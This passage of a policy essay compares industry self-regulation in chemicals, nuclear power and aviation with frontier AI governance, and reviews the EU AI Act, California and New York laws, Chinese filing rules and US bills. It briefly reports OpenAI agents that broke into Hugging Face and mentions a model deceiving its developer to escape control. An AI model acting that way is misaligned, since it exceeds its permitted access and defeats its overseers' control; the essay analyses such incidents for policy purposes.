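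The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a result he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in that role said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

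A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was much less critical of delegation. In January 2020 it judged the system sound and recommended improving it. The safety record gives that view some support, since delegation was routine from 2010 to 2018 and only one passenger died in an accident on a large American airline in those years. Congress also kept delegation, but required the FAA to approve each employee doing this work and prohibited companies from interfering with it. Delegation failed on the 737 MAX because the people with the important information worked for Boeing, and the FAA had too few people to find it independently.

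### Which conditions for success does frontier AI have?

Andrew King, quoted in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that effective schemes discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners, and that they also have impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. The four cases add two more conditions, a small membership and a shared fate, meaning one company's accident hurts every member. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

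| Condition | Responsible Care | 33/50 | INPO | Aircraft certification | Frontier AI, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | From 2005, on procedures | Public but unverified data | Strong | Weak for the 737 MAX | Partial |
| Penalties | Hardly any | None | Higher premiums, embarrassment | Loss of certification, fines | None set in advance |
| Few members | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
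| Shared fate | Yes | Weak | Very strong | Weak | Some |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Only for existing laws | Only for existing laws | Yes | Yes, but understaffed | Not in the United States |

AI has some good outside testers, including the British institute and CAISSI, but developers can refuse them. The September 2026 accord promises auditors who will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, which is uncomfortably close to what Responsible Care's auditors certified. Outsiders also have nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox warned that their study would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is one of them. The comparison with chemicals fails because dangerous abilities are much harder to measure than emissions. An AI developer may change its model several times before an auditor returns, so a three-year certificate would be nearly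 useless.

Penalties are the easiest part of INPO to copy. Insurers could charge an AI developer more if it did badly in an inspection, and the signatories of the accord could agree to this without a new law. Nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from, so a shortage of past AI disasters doesn't rule this out. But INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run control room looked like, and nobody has comparable experience of running very capable AI safely. The government can impose severe penalties on AI companies, such as export controls, but a company that skips an audit under the accord doesn't automatically face them.

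The accord has only six signatories, so every chief executive can know how the others are doing. But the power companies in INPO mostly sold electricity in their own regions at regulated prices, so an engineer could show another company how to avoid an accident without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a useful safety technique may also reveal how a model works. INPO also covered every commercial reactor in the country, while the accord leaves out Microsoft and all the Chinese developers.

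AI developers share a fate to some extent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all signed the accord after their models' break-ins. But customers who lose faith in one AI developer can move to another, whereas households near Three Mile Island couldn't choose a different reactor, so a modest AI accident may even help the developer's competitors. Only an accident bad enough to turn the public against the whole technology would make AI developers as afraid as power companies were in 1979. Even that fear may not be enough to make self-regulation work, since Bhopal frightened the chemical companies and the programme they produced still didn't reduce pollution.

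The United States has no regulator that can refuse a frontier model because its developer failed an industry inspection. CAISI comes closest in expertise, but its small budget would make it hard to avoid the FAA's mistake of relying on what the manufacturer chooses to report. The Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 looked a little like the closure of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. However, the nuclear commission had its own inspectors and published rules, and the owner of a closed reactor could find out what it had to fix. Closing a reactor also removes most of the danger, while withdrawing an AI model does so only if nobody else has the weights.

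## What do binding rules add to voluntary commitments?

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by taking a frontier model off the market. California has had a narrower law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. All three laws contain duties that companies had already accepted voluntarily, which makes it easier to see what a law adds.

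### The EU's AI Act

The Act's strictest duties cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its most serious risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The American framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, but the EU's duties apply to the largest models even if their weights are public.

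The Act leaves most of the detail to the code of practice, whose three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, which applies only to the largest models, a company writes a safety framework, sends the Commission a report on each new model, and usually brings in outside evaluators. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

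When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty, and the leading Chinese developers were also absent from the list. Meta gained less by refusing than it would have under a purely voluntary scheme, because the Act still applies to it. Mistral never published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, but the code requires it to give the Commission one for any model above the threshold.

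The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk, as Gao (2026) writes in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they launch a model, as they would under a licensing system.

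So far the Commission has mostly requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the largest models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says that more than 30 companies received them, but gives the date as 1 September. Mätzler is more likely to have the date right, having represented AI developers before the regulator.

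On 11 September, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). No fine or recall appears to have followed, so nobody knows how the Commission's strongest powers work in practice, though four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case.

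### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

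The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments the following March, and that they limit the main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. The law now resembles California's, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York cannot enforce it yet.

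| Subject | Voluntary promise | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by early 2025 (Seoul) | Give it to the Commission and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| New models | Publish reports (2023) | Report to the Commission | Publish a report at launch |
| Incidents | Share information in general (2023) | Report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
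| Model weights | Protect them (2023) | Protect them adequately | Describe the protection in the framework |
| Largest penalty | None set | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a European fine of €1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is about €1 million. California's law therefore, like voluntary commitments, relies more on companies' fear of embarrassment than on fines.

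California's attorney general has apparently not fined anyone under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Without SB 53, the dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and OpenAI could have ended it by ignoring the critics. The law gave the attorney general a reason to investigate, although OpenAI could cite the ambiguous wording in its defence.

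Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's law helped much when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in to California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June avoided this problem by not requiring actual harm, but it omitted another case that the states cover, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

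The EU's code gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack connected with their models, but in July the Commission could not yet enforce it. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it no longer has to rely entirely on what developers tell it.

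### China's filing rules

China combines compulsory rules with voluntary industry pledges. Since August 2023, the government has required companies to file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public. This covers most chatbots. Officials check each service's answers to long lists of questions, many of them political, and had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. The filing rules show that a government can routinely require approval without stopping its developers from competing. But the rules mainly control what chatbots tell Chinese users, and they did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of a model that rivals Mythos 5 at hacking.

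### Three bills in Congress

The current American proposals grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four more sponsors from both parties. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

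*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and three House members are circulating a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
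|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Who examines models | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside each company |
| How the government could stop a release | By blocking a dangerous model | By refusing approval, which every advanced model would need | By an order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Grounds | Danger, without binding federal safety standards | No approval | Unacceptable danger; models must also meet government standards |
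| Status on 4 December 2026 | Not passed | Just announced | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would turn the de facto licensing of June 2026 into formal licensing. A company would at least know that it needed approval, which OpenAI could not be sure of when it held back GPT-5.6. The SAFE AI Act would go further by covering models that a company uses only internally. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow.

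A right of appeal matters most for emergency orders, which could take a product off the market overnight. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act, promises "due process" but describes no appeal procedure. Unless a bill provides otherwise, a company can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. Even that would improve on export controls, which are mostly exempt from such review. A good bill would also require written reasons within days and set a deadline for a ruling, because a company loses sales while it waits, even if it eventually wins.

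None of the bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress, but the president can veto what it passes.

The bills may matter before any of them passes, since companies keep voluntary promises better when a law looks likely. In the same week that Schiff announced his bill, the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The September accord had set no date. The timing could be a coincidence. The accord still has no penalty for missing the deadline, but a date makes it obvious which companies have missed it.

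### Why do some companies want binding rules?

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". Under the plan, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year, secure their model weights, and report critical incidents.

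Under the plan, CAISI would recommend changes to a model but could not block it. The developer would decide whether to launch, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline for an evaluation, the developer could launch without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. That is a serious weakness while the centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, but OpenAI asks Congress to give CAISI more money and expertise before the mandatory tests begin.

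The proposed duty to report incidents also has a gap, because it covers only "deployed models" and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face the following month was unreleased. OpenAI separately proposes regular outside assessments of powerful models used internally. These might catch some of the dangers but would not give anyone prompt notice of a break-in.

In return, OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, agrees that a federal law must replace the state ones, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That is often true, but it is a weak objection to the current state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI itself describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as harmonised, so complying with all three can't be much harder than complying with one. Replacing them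 with a weaker federal law would leave the public less protected. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state law.

A company may also want a law because it binds competitors. In September, Schiff welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation and said legislation was needed to cover everyone, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). A developer that already pays for testing and security loses little if the law requires both, while a rival that has neglected them has to start paying. A law that applied to all American developers would also reduce the competitive pressure that led OpenAI and Anthropic to weaken their promises to pause, though it would not bind Chinese developers that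 stay out of the American market.

A less flattering explanation is that companies want a weak law now to avoid a strong one later. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now, and could exhaust Congress's interest in the subject.

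All of these motives can exist in the same company, and its public support for "regulation" doesn't show which is strongest. Its proposals on specific rules that would hurt its business are better evidence. OpenAI accepts mandatory tests and audits but rejects a veto over launches, the power that could hurt it most. That suggests it wants predictable duties and control over its own releases.

### The case against binding rules

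#### Laws age quickly

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that supports independent verification of AI, says that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" (quoted by Capitol Releases). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would start 18 months after it passed. If AI's hacking abilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, they would grow about 14-fold in that time.

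Legislators can reduce this problem by putting lasting duties in the law and the details in rules that are easier to change. The EU's duty to reduce serious risks should still make sense in ten years, and the Commission can adjust the computing threshold without passing a new act. The EU has changed the Act itself, postponing its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027. That change gave companies more time, so it doesn't show that the EU can tighten its rules quickly.

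Companies can revise voluntary commitments faster than governments can revise binding rules, but that is an advantage only if the changes improve safety. Anthropic's most important revision of 2026 removed its implied promise to pause.

#### Regulators lack expertise

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026. That is very few to examine the models of more than 30 companies. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but it will depend heavily on what developers send it.

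This is a good argument against giving a weak regulator many complicated jobs, but it doesn't favour voluntary cooperation, which needs the same experts. The British institute became good at finding flaws without legal powers, which suggests that expertise comes from money and interesting work, and that legal powers can be added later.

The FRONTIER Act's supporters want to get around the shortage by licensing private verifiers. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends this by arguing that the necessary tests "don't exist yet", so competing organisations should develop them. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that there are only about five frontier developers, and that government testers could be faster and more independent. The institute has the better argument, since a large market of verifiers would make more sense if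 hundreds of companies needed testing.

#### Compliance can become paperwork

Requiring outside certificates in the chemical industry produced no discernible fall in pollution. SB 53 could similarly have little effect, because most of its duties concern documents, and a company that publishes an undemanding framework and follows it has complied. Industry groups also complain that audits are intrusive. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group, said that the auditing rules in the June draft could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

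Documents are still useful if outsiders can compare them with what a company does. The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex was possible because OpenAI had published both a framework and a report on the model. Public documents also let customers and researchers judge the company for themselves. Paperwork is more likely to be empty when only the regulator sees it, as with most reports under the EU's code, unless the regulator tests some of the claims itself. The Commission can do that but has not yet shown publicly that it will.

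#### Companies may become less frank

The strongest objection to binding rules is that a developer that expects a fine may tell government testers less. That could weaken the clearest success of voluntary cooperation, in which testers find flaws and developers fix them. When officials demand documents, they get the ones they listed, but an engineer who trusts the testers may also mention something they didn't think to ask about.

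However, companies can also hold back when they face no penalty, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to do with Britain's institute. A legal right to test models would have protected the institute from that. ARI (2026), a letter to Senate leaders from Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups, argues that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". A law cannot force people to be candid, but it can require them to disclose a minimum amount of information.

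### Laws that build on voluntary cooperation

#### Enforcing a company's own framework

SB 53 lets each company choose most of its safety measures, then makes it illegal to ignore them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around laws of this kind. Such laws suit a field where nobody is sure which measures work best, and they stop a company from quietly dropping a measure that has become inconvenient.

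Binding rules don't stop a company from openly dropping a measure it promised. California requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so this law would also have allowed Anthropic to remove its promise to pause. The law may even discourage clear promises, because a precise sentence is easier to enforce than a vague one. A regulator can prevent this by setting minimum requirements and letting companies exceed them. The EU does something close to this, since the Commission can decide that a company's measures aren't good enough.

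#### Protecting people who share information

Aviation has a good way of encouraging people to report problems frankly. Since the 1970s American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system works partly because NASA doesn't regulate pilots.

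A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reports a dangerous ability or a near miss, and punish one that hides it. CAISI would be an awkward choice to collect the reports, because it belongs to the department that controls exports. The rule would also have to exclude break-ins, or a company could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it. Developers also need some protection when they talk to each other. Their lawyers worry that sharing threat intelligence and lessons from incidents could violate competition law, so OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" that developers may share them.

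#### Making developers pay for harm

Liability means a company has to compensate the people it harms. It leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually understands its model better than any regulator. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The safeguard prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a developer that would have to pay for the accident should buy it. If the developer expects to pay nothing, it saves $20 million by skipping the safeguard.

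Liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $500 billion, the developer can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it may ignore safeguards that would be well worth their cost to society. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but no insurer could cover a $5 trillion loss. This is a reason to have tests and emergency powers as well as liability.

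State legislators retreated from liability after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the next bills focused on transparency instead. The SAFE AI Act would bring liability back by making developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's plan says only that liability rules should offer no "blanket safe harbors" and does not specify what a victim would have to prove.

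Liability also needs the reporting rules to work, because a victim such as Hugging Face can't sue until it knows whose agents broke in.
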